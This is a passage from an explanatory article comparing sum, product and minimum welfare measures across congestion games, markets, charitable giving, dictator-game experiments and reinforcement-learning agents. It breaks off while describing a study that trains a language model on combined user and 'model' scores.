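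*Nash Social Welfare in Selfish and Online Load Balancing* (2020) had already used the product for a similar problem, in which people choose machines for their jobs and want to finish quickly. According to Shilov and colleagues, Vittorio Bilò and his coauthors derived tight bounds for jobs of equal and unequal sizes, and the new method reproduces their bound of 2^p, where p is the highest power of the load in the delay formula. The bound is 2 when delays grow linearly.

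*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) reports a price of anarchy of 5/2 for the sum when players of equal size choose sets of resources with linear delays. If each player needs only one resource and all have the same options, it is 4/3. Load balancing with equal jobs that can't all run on every machine lies between these cases, so its price of anarchy for the sum must be between 4/3 and 5/2.

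A small example shows why one shouldn't read 2 as a smaller loss than 5/2. Suppose two people each have one job to run. One machine takes one hour per job, another takes two, and every job finishes when its machine has completed all its jobs. If both people use the faster machine, each waits two hours, and neither would gain by moving. In the best outcome, one waits one hour and the other waits two. This lowers the total wait from four hours to three, a ratio of 1.33, and the geometric mean from two hours to about 1.41, a ratio of 1.41, so the loss is larger when measured by the product.

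Minimizing the product of costs also favors unequal burdens, which reverses the usual argument for the product. A planner who minimizes the sum of two people's costs prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1), but one who minimizes the product prefers (9, 1), because 9 is less than 16. To favor equality, a planner has to maximize the product of what each person saves relative to some worse outcome.

### Road tolls

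The traffic study by Shilov and colleagues does this by subtracting each traveler's cost from the highest cost at which they would still travel. The authors first consider two travelers and three roads, one of which slows down as it fills up. One traveler cares more about time and the other more about distance and money. They calculate the price of anarchy with no toll on the crowded road and with a toll of 4:

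| Welfare measure | No toll | Toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Product | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Minimum | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll increases the welfare loss if welfare is measured by the sum of travelers' utilities, reduces it if measured by the product, and leaves it unchanged if measured by the minimum. The paper concludes that the appropriate toll depends on how far one can compare travelers' utilities.

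They then simulate traffic in Zurich, with 525 road segments and 14,178 trips by business travelers, commuters and leisure travelers. As the toll rises, the price of anarchy tends to increase at first and then fall. It peaks at a toll of about 0.00016 francs per kilometer when welfare is measured by the sum, and 0.00022 when it is measured by the minimum. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs substantially reduces the loss measured by the sum, but not the loss measured by the product or the minimum. Measured by the minimum, no toll in the range they studied is more efficient than having none.

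These results show that the measures can disagree on a realistic road network, but they are a poor guide to setting tolls. A toll of 0.00016 francs per kilometer adds less than a fifth of a centime to a ten-kilometer trip. The study also compares each equilibrium with the best traffic pattern under the same toll, and counts the toll as a cost to travelers without counting any benefit from the revenue. A toll could therefore bring the ratio closer to 1 by making the best pattern worse, even if it left every traveler worse off. In the study's formula for the product, the sizes of the three groups cancel out of the ratio, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

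### When altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse

Concern for others removes the loss in the prisoner's dilemma once players who add give each other's payoffs a weight above 0.5. In other games it can increase the loss. Chen and colleagues study players who add α times everyone else's costs or payoffs to their own, and measure welfare by the sum of the actual costs or payoffs, leaving out the players' feelings about each other. The table shows the most that players can lose in the worst equilibrium:

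| Game | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sets of resources with linear delays | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Sharing the cost of facilities, 10 players | 10 | 20 | unlimited |
| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing one resource each, same options for all | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

The general formulas are (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) for the first row, n/(1 − α) for the second, where n is the number of players, and 4/(3 + α) for the last. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had earlier found the first and last formulas.

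Altruism can do harm when people share costs. Suppose two people share a facility that costs 4, so each pays 2, when an equally good one costs 1. A selfish person would leave and pay 1, and the other would soon follow. But when the first person leaves, the other's bill rises from 2 to 4. At α = 1/2, the first person counts this increase as a cost of 1, which cancels the saving from leaving. Both can therefore stay out of consideration for each other and pay four times as much as necessary. At α = 1, they would stay however expensive the facility was, because the first to leave adds 1 to the total bill until the other leaves too.

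Altruism improves the best equilibrium. With ten people sharing costs, the bound on its welfare loss falls from 2.93 at α = 0 to 1.96 at α = 1/2 and 1 at α = 1. With linear delays, the bound is 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 over the same range. Caring about others therefore helps people who can coordinate on a good outcome, but it may keep those who can't in a bad one.

In valid utility games, such as shops choosing locations, players choose resources that together produce a total value with diminishing returns, and each player gets at least what their own choice adds to it. Suppose one player must take site 1 or site 2, another may take site 1 or stay out, and each occupied site adds 1 to the total. If the first takes site 1 and the second stays out, the total is 1 instead of 2. Neither player can raise the total by switching alone, so caring more about it gives neither a reason to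 move. The payoffs are 1 and 0, so their product is 0 and the loss measured by the product is infinite.

The improvement in the table's last row disappears if players randomize. When each of m players picks one of m identical machines at random, their expected total delay is 2m − 1, compared with m if each takes a different machine. Chen and colleagues prove that picking at random is an equilibrium for any α from 0 to 1, and its price of anarchy approaches 2 as m grows.

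*Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2013) explains why altruism affects some bounds and not others. In a social contribution game, each player's cost is the amount his presence adds to the total cost. The others' combined cost is the same as if he weren't there, so his move can't affect it, and caring about it doesn't change how he plays. Many other games have a related social contribution game in which every player's cost is at least as high. Rahn and Schäfer prove that a smoothness bound for the related game also holds for the original at every level of altruism. For valid utility games, the related game is also a valid utility game, so the bound stays at 2.

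Their method also covers players who care about some people more than others. With linear delays, the loss can then reach a factor of 17/3, or about 5.67, compared with 3 when everyone cares fully about everyone. In the worst case, each player cares about the people using the resources he should move to but not about those sharing his current ones, so he stays where he is to avoid delaying the first group.

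All these bounds assume that players add utilities. The product's smoothness proof can be adapted to players who maximize own · other^α by multiplying each d_i by r^α, where r is the factor by which player i's switch changes the others' payoffs. In the 4, 3, 2, 1 game at α = 1, a player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation gets 1 and doubles the other's payoff, so d_i becomes 2. The condition then holds with λ = 1 and Λ = 1.5. The bound of 1.5 equals the actual loss, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium at α = 1. So bounds for multiplicative concern are possible, but the figures in the table don't carry over, and each class of games needs its own proof.

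Adding and multiplying may lead to considerably different losses. In the cost-sharing example, suppose each person minimizes his own cost times the other's cost raised to the power α. If the shared facility costs c, staying gives (c/2)^(1+α) and leaving gives c^α, so both can remain only if c is at most 2^(1+α). This limits the loss to a factor of 2.83 at α = 1/2 and 4 at α = 1, whereas players who add could stay at a facility of any price at α = 1. With n people, the limit stays below 2.72·n. Multiplying helps in this case because it tolerates unequal costs, and someone must accept a temporarily unequal bill before both can move to the cheaper facility.

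### Markets that maximize the product

Markets are another setting for self-interested choice, and under some conditions they lose no welfare as measured by the product of utilities. In a Fisher market, buyers have fixed budgets that are useful only for buying the goods on sale, and prices adjust until buyers want exactly the goods available. Suppose two buyers have a budget of 1 each, and there is one divisible unit each of goods A and B. Buyer 1 values A at 3 and B at 1, and buyer 2 values A at 2 and B at 1.

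The market clears at prices of 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B. Buyer 1 gets 2.25 units of utility per unit of money from A and 1.5 from B, so he spends his whole budget on A and gets three quarters of it. Buyer 2 gets 1.5 from either good and buys the rest of A and all of B. Their utilities are 2.25 and 1.5.

No division has a larger product than the market's. If buyer 1 gets a fraction x of A and buyer 2 gets everything else, the product is 3x·(3 − 2x), which is largest at x = 3/4. The total is then 3.75, but giving A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2 would produce 4. The market's price of anarchy is therefore 1 when measured by the product and 1.07 when measured by the sum. The difference is the price of fairness, which arises here even though no one is aiming for fairness.

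The reason lies in how buyers compare goods. With linear utilities, every good a buyer purchases gives him the same utility per unit of money, which is his total utility u divided by his budget b. If v is the value of such a good to him and p its price, then v/p = u/b, or:

b·v/u = p

The left-hand side, b·v/u, is also the rate at which b·log u rises as the buyer gets more of the good. Since everyone faces the same prices, moving a little of a good from one of its buyers to anyone else can't raise the weighted sum of logarithms. The market therefore maximizes the weighted product, with budgets as the weights. In the example, b·v/u for good A is 3/2.25 for buyer 1 and 2/1.5 for buyer 2, both equal to the price of 4/3.

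Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved this for linear utilities in 1959, and Eisenberg extended it in 1961. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (Garg, Tao and Végh, 2024) states the conditions. Each utility function must be concave and homogeneous of degree one, so that doubling all the goods in a bundle doubles its utility. Linear, Cobb–Douglas, Leontief and other CES utilities over goods all qualify. Buyers must also take prices as given.

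The result shows that a market can maximize the weighted product, but not that the weights are justified. A buyer with ten times another's budget has ten times the weight, so the market's outcome is only as fair as the distribution of budgets. With equal budgets, the outcome maximizes the unweighted product, and no buyer prefers another's bundle.

Markets no longer maximize the product when utility isn't proportional to the size of a bundle. For example, if two buyers with equal budgets want a single good, one buyer's utility might be the square root of the amount they get, while the other's is proportional to it. The market gives each buyer half because both spend their whole budget on the good. But the product is largest when the buyer with square-root utility gets a third, as in the earlier split of 10. The geometric mean of the buyers' utilities under the market split is about 96 percent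 of the maximum.

Garg and colleagues prove that, for any concave utilities, the budget-weighted geometric mean of the buyers' utilities at equilibrium is at least 69 percent of its maximum. The proof scales the budgets to add up to 1 and compares each buyer's equilibrium bundle with the one he would get in the allocation that maximizes the weighted product. If that second bundle costs c at market prices and his budget b is smaller, he could still afford a fraction b/c of it. Because his utility is concave, this fraction would give him at least b/c of the full bundle's utility, so he loses at most a factor of c/b. Let B be the combined budget of all the buyers who can't afford their bundles. Those bundles cost at most 1 in total, so the budget-weighted sum of the logarithms of the losses is at most B·log(1/B). This bound is largest when B is 1/e, about 0.37, where it equals 1/e. The geometric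 mean is therefore at least (1/e)^(1/e), or about 0.69, of its maximum.

In the worst case, one buyer has a budget of 1 and wants good 1, while another has a budget of about 1.72 and mainly wants good 2. The second buyer can use almost all of good 2, but not the whole, and gets a tiny benefit from good 1. He has no other use for the rest of his money, so he spends it on good 1 and leaves the first buyer with little more than a third of that good. A planner who maximized the product would give each buyer the good he wants.

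This guarantee applies to the geometric mean, not to each buyer's utility. Garg and colleagues describe a market with two equilibria in which one of n buyers gets a utility of 1 in the first and 1/n in the second. For many utility functions, including any sum of separate concave terms for each good, they prove that maximizing the product gives every buyer at least half the highest utility he gets in any equilibrium. A planner can also compute this maximum efficiently when utilities are concave, whereas finding an equilibrium can be intractable.

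### Buyers who influence prices

In small markets, buyers can gain by considering how their own behavior affects prices. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, compare two ways to run such a market. In the Fisher mechanism, buyers report how much they value the goods, and the organizer computes the market equilibrium for those reports. In the Trading Post mechanism, buyers divide their budgets among the goods, and each gets a share of a good in proportion to what they spent on it. The table shows the worst possible loss in the geometric mean:

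| Utilities over goods | Fisher mechanism | Trading Post |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | between 1.44 and 2 | at most 2 |
| Leontief, n buyers | n | as close to 1 as desired |

The bound of 2 for Trading Post holds for all concave utilities, under the condition that at least two buyers want each good.

In one example, a buyer exploits the Fisher mechanism by misreporting his values. Buyer 1 wants only good A, and buyer 2 values A and B at 0.5 each. With equal budgets and honest reports, buyer 1 gets A and buyer 2 gets B. If buyer 2 claims that B is almost worthless to him, the price of B falls to nearly zero. He still gets all of B, since nobody else wants it, and spends almost his whole budget on about half of A. This raises his true utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and halves buyer 1's.

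Buyers with Leontief utilities can reduce welfare more in the Fisher mechanism than in Trading Post because a false report can change the prices of goods they spend nothing on. In Trading Post, buyers affect only the prices of goods they pay for, and one buyer's deviation doesn't change how others spend their money.

In the market with values of (3, 1) and (2, 1), strategic buyers in Trading Post would spend about 0.75 and 0.67 on A and the rest on B. Buyer 1 no longer puts his whole budget into A, because his own spending raises its price. His utility falls from 2.25 to 2.02, while buyer 2's rises from 1.50 to 1.51. The geometric mean of their utilities is about 5 percent below its maximum, and their total is 3.53 out of a possible 4.

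Brânzei and colleagues also describe a mechanism by Richard Cole and colleagues in which honesty is always a buyer's best strategy. With linear or Leontief utilities, it guarantees each buyer at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the utility they would get in the market equilibrium. But it has to leave some goods unallocated, which makes it unsuitable for many real settings.

### Giving to shared causes

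A gift to a charity, unlike a purchase, benefits everyone who cares about that charity. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies donors who have already set aside a fixed amount and choose only how to divide it. Each donor has a Leontief utility, which in the simplest case is the smallest total that any charity she supports receives from all donors.

In one example, one donor gives $900 and supports charities A, B and C, while another gives $100 and supports C and D. If each splits her money equally, C gets $350 and D only $50. The second donor would then prefer to move money from C to D. In the only equilibrium, A, B and C get $300 each, all from the first donor, and D gets $100 from the second. The donors' utilities are 300 and 100.

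Brandt and colleagues prove that such donors always have exactly one equilibrium distribution, and that it maximizes the product of their utilities, weighted by their contributions. The equilibrium is therefore on the Pareto frontier. Donors can find it without an organizer by repeatedly adjusting their spending to what the others gave. The equilibrium in the example does fall short on the unweighted sum. Giving each charity $250 would raise total utility from 400 to 500, but it would spend $150 of the first donor's money on a charity she doesn't support. Maximizing the sum weighted by contributions would give D nothing.

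The efficiency of the equilibrium depends on the donors having Leontief utilities. Suppose two donors give $300 each. The first supports A and C, and the second supports B and C. With Leontief utilities, each donor's utility is the smaller of the amounts her two charities receive. In equilibrium, each gives $200 to the charity only she supports and $100 to C, so all three charities get $200. Moving a dollar from A to C would lower the first donor's utility by 1 without helping the second, because B would still get only $200.

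Now suppose the donors have Cobb–Douglas utilities, the square roots of A·C and B·C. Giving each charity $200 is again the only equilibrium, because each donor wants her own charity and C to end up with equal amounts, but this time it is inefficient. Moving a dollar from A to C barely affects the first donor, who values both equally at the margin, but clearly benefits the second, who gets more of C and no less of B. If each donor moved $50 to C, the charities would get $150, $150 and $300, and both donors' utilities would rise from 200 to about 212. Neither donor makes the move alone because only she would lose from underfunding her own charity, while both would gain from the extra money for C. The price of anarchy is 1.06 by both the sum and the geometric mean.

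Self-interested play can also lose welfare when donors have linear utilities, meaning that each donor cares only about a weighted total of the amounts the charities receive. Brandt and colleagues report that in some of these cases every equilibrium is inefficient.

The Cobb–Douglas donors would do better if they cared about each other. If each gave the other's utility a weight of α, then in the symmetric equilibrium each would leave 600/(3 + α) dollars for her own charity, whether she added the weighted utilities or multiplied them. This amount falls from $200 at α = 0 to the efficient $150 at α = 1.

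## Evidence on whether people add or multiply

Economists have tested which formula people use by having them share money with strangers. Few people follow either the sum or the product exactly. Estimates of r range from almost 1 to far below 0, and in two of the main experiments the median is closer to 0 (the product) than to 1 (the sum). But these experiments involve small amounts of money, and they don't show how people who seem to multiply respond to one another's gifts.

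### How the price of giving reveals the formula

Most of the evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one person divides something with an anonymous recipient who can't respond. In the simplest version, the recipient gets a dollar for every dollar the giver gives up. Someone who gives half may be multiplying the two payoffs, equalizing them, or adding them with equal weights, since a person who adds with equal weights doesn't care who gets the money. Experimenters can distinguish these rules by varying the price of giving, which is how much the giver loses for each unit the recipient gains.

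Andreoni and Miller (2002) did this in *Giving According to GARP*. In one of their budgets, a student had 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to the student and 1 to the recipient, so the price of giving was 3. Another budget reversed these values, for a price of 1/3. Each point was worth 10 cents. The table compares the average gifts with what givers would do if they weighted both payoffs equally:

| Giver | Tokens given at a price of 3 | Tokens given at a price of 1/3 |
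|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the sum | 0 | 40 |
| Maximizes the product | 20 | 20 |
| Maximizes the minimum | 30 | 10 |
| Average student | 8.0 | 12.8 |

A giver who multiplies with more weight on her own payoff gives fewer than 20 tokens, but still gives the same number at both prices. A person's average gift therefore indicates the weight she puts on the recipient's payoff, and how her gifts change with the price indicates r. If someone never gives, her choices don't provide any information about r.

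### Andreoni and Miller's students

The 176 participants were economics students. Most faced eight budgets, and the last group faced eleven. They all knew that the experimenters would pick one of their choices at random and carry it out.

Before estimating anything, Andreoni and Miller checked whether each student's choices were consistent. If a student picks one division when she could have afforded another, she must consider the first at least as good. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out sets of choices that contradict each other in this sense. If someone's choices satisfy GARP, some well-behaved objective could have produced them, though not necessarily a CES one. Eighteen students violated at least one of the axioms they tested, and only three did so seriously. Among simulated students who chose at random, 78 percent had violations with eight budgets and 95 percent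 with eleven.

Forty students always kept everything, 25 always equalized the payoffs, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever got more points from them, as an adder with equal weights would. Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the other 100 students to the closest of these three patterns and estimated one CES objective for each group:

| Closest pattern | Share of all students, including exact matches | r for the inexact matches | Weight on own payoff |
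|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 47% | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Minimum | 30% | −0.35 | 0.65 |
| Sum | 22% | 0.67 | 0.58 |

They also tried the product, but the CES form fit all three groups better, as expected, since the CES family includes the product. Each group's r also differed from 0 by much more than sampling error, which is more informative. Some students may still have multiplied. There was no category for them, so they would have been placed in one of the three groups, where the estimate describes dozens of people.

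The average gifts are a poor guide to how individual students chose. A single person who gave the average amounts, 8.0 tokens at the high price and 12.8 at the low price, would have an r of about 0.22, not far from the product. But if every student had exactly followed whichever of the three patterns was closest to their own choices, none would have been multiplying, and the averages would still have been almost the same, at 9.1 and 12.0 tokens.

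### Fifty choices per person

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) collected many more choices in *Individual Preferences for Giving* so that they could estimate r for each person separately. They showed 76 Berkeley undergraduates 50 randomly drawn budget lines on a screen, and the students clicked on the division they wanted on each one.

Using fifty budgets instead of eight also makes the test of consistency harder. On a scale where 1 means no contradictions, simulated students who chose at random averaged 0.91 with eight budgets but only 0.60 with fifty. Of the real students, 54 scored above 0.90.

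Twenty students always kept everything. After excluding the most selfish and the least consistent, Fisman and colleagues estimated r for the remaining 45:

| Estimated r | Students |
|---|---|
| About 1 (sum) | 2 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 22 |
| About 0 (product) | 5 |
| Negative, but not extremely so | 14 |
| Far below 0 (minimum) | 2 |

They conclude that a "significant majority" cared more about raising the total than about reducing differences, but this was true of only 24 of the 45, barely more than half. The median estimate is 0.14, so the product describes a typical student in this group better than the sum does.

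The five students near the product all put a weight between 0.50 and 0.53 on their own payoff. With equal weights, the product is largest at the midpoint of the budget line. A student who clicked near the middle of every line without thinking about the payoffs would therefore look like a multiplier, so spending a constant share at every price may not reflect a view about fairness.

Dividing money between oneself and a stranger also differs from dividing it between other people, as a planner does. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2007) added three-person budgets to the published version of *Individual Preferences for Giving* to separate the two kinds of tradeoff.

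### Larger and more varied samples

*The Distributional Preferences of Americans* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2014) reports results from the 50-budget experiment, run online with 1,002 adults. Eighty-five almost always equalized the payoffs, and only five closely followed either the sum or the product with equal weights. The median r was −0.18. With equal weights, a person with this r would give 50 of 100 tokens if each was worth 1 to both people, and 46 if each was worth 3 to the recipient but still 1 to the giver, whereas a person who multiplied would give 50 in both cases.

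For 285 people, r was significantly above 0, and for 245 it was significantly below. The other 472 are statistically indistinguishable from multipliers, but they shouldn't all be counted as multipliers, because some gave too little for their response to the price to be clear and others chose erratically. The average consistency score was 0.86.

People with elite educations lean further toward the sum. A 2015 study in *Science* by Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits compared 208 Yale Law School students with 309 Americans aged 40 or under. The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) reports that almost 80 percent of the law students focused on efficiency, compared with just under 50 percent of the general sample. A third group was made up of Berkeley undergraduates and Americans with graduate degrees and household incomes above $100,000. Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill* reports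 that people in this group who focused on efficiency outnumbered those who focused on equality by about three to two.

"Efficiency-focused" here means only that a person spends a smaller share on the recipient when giving becomes more expensive, which is true of anyone with r above 0. The 80 percent are therefore not all adders, because some of them have an r much closer to 0 than to 1.

A large later study suggests that how much people care about others and how they combine payoffs are separate traits. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022) gave the same task to 284 American physicians, who could earn up to $250. About 32 percent put at least as much weight on the stranger as on themselves, roughly twice the share in the general sample. Yet the physicians' values of r were nearly the same as the general population's. Medical students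 had higher values of r, which Li and colleagues think may be due to age.

*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, a 2025 study of MBA students, uses a different method and doesn't estimate r. It found that the students tolerate more inequality than other Americans and respond more strongly when redistribution is costly. In ProMarket, its authors report that business undergraduates at the same university behaved almost identically. These results agree with those from Yale, but they can't show whether the students are closer to adding or to multiplying.

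The estimated preferences seem fairly stable and relevant outside the laboratory. *The distributional preferences of Americans, 2013–2016* (Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's preferences in 2013 strongly predicted their preferences in 2016. *Distributional preferences and political behavior* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2017) shows that people who focused on equality were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012. But circumstances also matter. *How Did Distributional Preferences Change During the Great Recession?* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2015) compares identical experiments run before and during the recession, and finds that participants during the recession were more selfish and more focused on efficiency.

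### Money, utility and the zero point

All these estimates describe how people combine amounts of money, which may differ from how they combine utilities, as in the token example with logarithmic utilities. If each person's utility is money raised to the power c, a giver who combines utilities with exponent r combines money with exponent c·r. An estimate of 0.5 could therefore come from someone who adds utilities (r = 1) when each utility is the square root of money (c = 0.5).

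Diminishing returns to wealth probably do not explain most of the results, since a gain of $16, the average in the Berkeley experiment, hardly changes what another dollar is worth to a student. Participants who equalize such small amounts seem to consider only the money in the experiment and to treat what each person had before as zero. Andreoni and Miller likewise interpret their payoffs as changes in consumption, though they add that people may care about total consumption.

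For a multiplier, this choice of zero determines which choices the experimenter observes. Suppose a student and a recipient have $1,000 each, and the student has another $10 to divide. If she maximizes the unweighted product of their total wealth, she gives away all $10 when the recipient gets $2 for each dollar she gives, and nothing when the recipient gets 50 cents. An adder would make the same choices. Some of the apparent adders in these experiments could therefore be multipliers with a lower zero point.

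Some people's choices don't fit any of these rules. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 students fixed divisions of tokens, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for the other person, and let them choose how much each token was worth, up to 10 cents. Choosing less than 10 cents costs both people money, so it lowers any sum, product or minimum with positive weights. Eight students did so at least once, mostly when the other person stood to get more than they did.

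The experiments also can't distinguish adding from a preference for concentrating benefits on one person, because both lead people to choose an end of a straight budget line. This preference may matter more for health than for money. *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* notes that formulas with a single inequality-aversion parameter assume people prefer to spread health gains widely, and that several studies have found exceptions.

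### Do multipliers match gifts?

In the earlier game with gifts of any size, players who multiply give more when they receive more. With a concern weight of 0.4, for example, they respond to a gift of 1 by giving about 0.79. No experiment appears to test this prediction directly. Dictator games can't test it, because the recipient has no move. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv chose dictator games for their study of Americans partly to exclude strategy and reciprocity.

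Reciprocity, the desire to repay kindness, also leads people to match gifts, so a test would have to separate it from multiplying. A computer could sometimes make the first transfer instead of the other player. A multiplier responds only to the resulting payoffs, so she would still give 0.79. A reciprocator would give less, because nobody had been kind to her. An adder with the same concern weight would give nothing in either case.

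Andreoni and Miller came closest to connecting individual estimates with strategic behavior. They used their results to predict choices in an earlier experiment, where people played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with randomly assigned partners and cooperated about 20 percent of the time. Given how rarely a player would meet a cooperator, the exact adders should cooperate, those close to adding should be indifferent, and everyone else should defect. The predicted cooperation rate is therefore 6 percent if none of the indifferent players cooperate and 22 percent if all of them do. The observed rate is within that range, but matching it requires most of the indifferent players to cooperate, and the comparison doesn't test whether anyone multiplies.

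In experiments on charitable giving, donors give to a third party rather than to each other. Someone who multiplies utilities should give less when others give more to the same recipient, because the recipient is already better off. Ottoni-Wilhelm and Vesterlund found that people do give less when others give more, but the reduction is smaller when others already give a lot. They attribute this pattern to altruism combined with a weaker "warm glow" from the act of giving. The product alone would predict that each extra dollar from others reduces a person's giving by the same amount until the person stops giving.

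*Dimensions of Donation Preferences* (Drouvelis and Marx, 2020) found instead that people donate more when their peers do. Multiplying predicts the opposite for gifts to a shared cause, even though this behavior looks like matching. Drouvelis and Marx attribute the increase to people's beliefs about how much one is expected to give.

Dictator games are also limited as predictors of cooperation because they don't measure what players believe about each other. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), which models players who add, argues that people outside the laboratory rarely know exactly how altruistic others are. The same uncertainty affects players who multiply, because their choice in the prisoner's dilemma can depend on how likely they think the other player is to cooperate. Even exact estimates of a player's weight and r may therefore not be enough to predict her choice.

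## Training learning agents on sums and products

A programmer can choose what a learning agent is trained to maximize, whereas experimenters can only infer how people combine payoffs. In two recent studies, agents trained on a product achieved a higher sum than agents trained on the sum. This is strange, because no agent can achieve a higher sum than one that actually maximizes it.

### How the learning signals differ

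Both studies use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing them, so that it takes rewarding actions more often. An agent's value, V, is the total reward it can expect under everyone's current policies. Each adjustment follows the gradient, the rate at which the objective changes as the policy changes. If everyone's reward counts equally, the gradients are:

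gradient of the sum = ∇V1 + ∇V2 + ...

gradient of the sum of logarithms = ∇V1/V1 + ∇V2/V2 + ...

Xu and colleagues prove a version of the second formula for games that last many steps, in which α multiplies the terms for the other agents. Dividing by V gives more weight to agents with lower values. Suppose two agents have values of 9 and 1, and an action would lower the first value by 0.5 and raise the second by 0.1. The action lowers the sum by 0.4, so training on the sum makes it less likely. It raises the sum of logarithms by about 0.1/1 − 0.5/9 = 0.04, so training on logarithms makes it more likely. Once the second agent's value has risen to 5, the same action lowers the sum of logarithms too. Training on logarithms is therefore like training on a weighted sum whose weights, 1/V, change as the values change.

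When values are near zero, these weights are as sensitive to small errors as the product itself. Learning agents only estimate their values. An estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.02 doubles an agent's weight, and a negative estimate reverses the signal. A common remedy is to set a floor above zero. For example, *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) requires every payoff to be at least slightly above zero when it computes the largest product.

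The product and its square root have different gradients from the logarithm. For two agents, the gradient of the plain product is V2·∇V1 + V1·∇V2, which almost vanishes when both values are small and doesn't explode near zero. The square root's gradient explodes when only one value is small. The three objectives can also have different optimal policies when outcomes are uncertain, as *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) shows for rewards that multiply over time.

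### Apples and a polluted river

Xu and colleagues tested the two objectives in Clean Up, a video game in which agents earn a reward for each apple they pick. Apples stop growing when a nearby river becomes too polluted. Any agent can clean the river, but it earns no reward for cleaning and can't pick apples at the same time.

Seven agents, each with its own neural networks, started at random positions and played episodes of 100 steps. Xu and colleagues kept the episodes short so that agents starting near the apples would have an advantage. In the main comparison every agent had full concern for the others (α = 1), so all seven shared one objective, either the sum of their values or the sum of those values' logarithms. The logarithm applies to each agent's expected reward from a given starting position, and the objective then averages over positions. The logarithmic objective is therefore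 ex post about where agents start and ex ante about everything afterwards.

By the end of training, the agents trained on logarithms picked about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. Those trained on the sum picked about 40. Only two of them learned to pick apples, and the others cleaned the river or did nothing. Their Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, was near 0.8. With seven agents it can't exceed 6/7, or about 0.86.

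Since 120 apples were attainable, the agents trained on the sum reached at most a third of the best total, so their result is weak evidence of what maximizing the sum would lead to.

Xu and colleagues blame the shared reward. Each agent receives credit for everyone's apples whatever it does, so it can learn little from its reward about its own actions. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If seven agents' rewards vary independently and equally, the standard deviation of their total is about 2.6 times that of one agent's reward, which makes the effect of one agent's choices harder to detect.

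They add that dividing by V reduces the weight of other agents' rewards, but it does so only for agents who are ahead. If all seven agents have the same value, division scales every term equally, and an agent's own reward is as hard to pick out as before. A more plausible benefit is that the whole team gets a strong signal when an agent with few apples picks one, which makes it harder for the team to settle into a pattern with only two pickers. Dividing by small values early in training may also have acted like a higher learning rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each objective would test this.

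Credit assignment also seems to have hurt the agents trained on logarithms. When Xu and colleagues varied α, agents with α = 0.7 picked the most apples. Agents with α = 1 picked the fewest and shared them least equally, even though they were the only ones whose exact objective was the team's product. With a less stable learning algorithm, α = 0.5 worked best, though the results were noisy.

The same thing happens under the sum. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, the software library that Xu and colleagues used, trained agents to maximize their own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. The table shows the mean returns, which for Clean Up come from longer episodes:

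| Weight on others' rewards | Clean Up | Harvest: Open | Gift Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 | 105 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 | 299 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 | 342 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 | 505 |

In Clean Up, agents with full concern for each other earned 45 percent less than agents with half that concern. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of credit assignment and to lazy agents who live off the others' work. Full concern was best in Harvest: Open, where agents must leave enough apples for regrowth, and in Gift Refinement, where tokens triple when an agent gives them away. The temptation to free-ride apparently mattered more there than the noisier reward signal.

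So Xu and colleagues compared the product with the sum at a setting where agents trained on the sum learn poorly in this game. A sum with α = 0.5 would have been a stronger baseline. They also trained for only 300,000 steps, whereas SocialJax can run a billion steps of a simpler game in about three hours.

Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no proof that their algorithms converge to an equilibrium, and that the version that produced the main results departs from the theory that justifies the standard algorithm. They note that apples grew back so quickly that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, so the experiment didn't test how the agents would share a scarce resource. They suggest repeating the experiment in other games and using a more recent learning algorithm for the sum.

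### A language model and its user

The other study, by Zhu and colleagues, applies the two formulas to an AI assistant. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on four kinds of task: difficult math problems, writing, ambiguous questions, and requests that were sometimes harmful. One version was trained to maximize a score for the user's welfare, another a score for the model's welfare, a third an equally weighted sum of the two scores, and a fourth the square root of their product.

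The "welfare" of the model has nothing to do with what it might feel or want. Both scores are weighted sums of things that matter to the people who build or use an assistant:

| Component | Weight in user score | Weight in model score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short reasoning | 0.3 | none |
| Correct format | none | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | none | 0.2 |

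The model writes the payoff table as part of its reasoning. Before answering, it estimates how well different kinds of response, such as a direct answer or a clarifying question, would serve the user and itself. A suitable length is 100 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the user score and 500 to 1,500 for the model score.

The next table gives the average user score, the average model score and their total:

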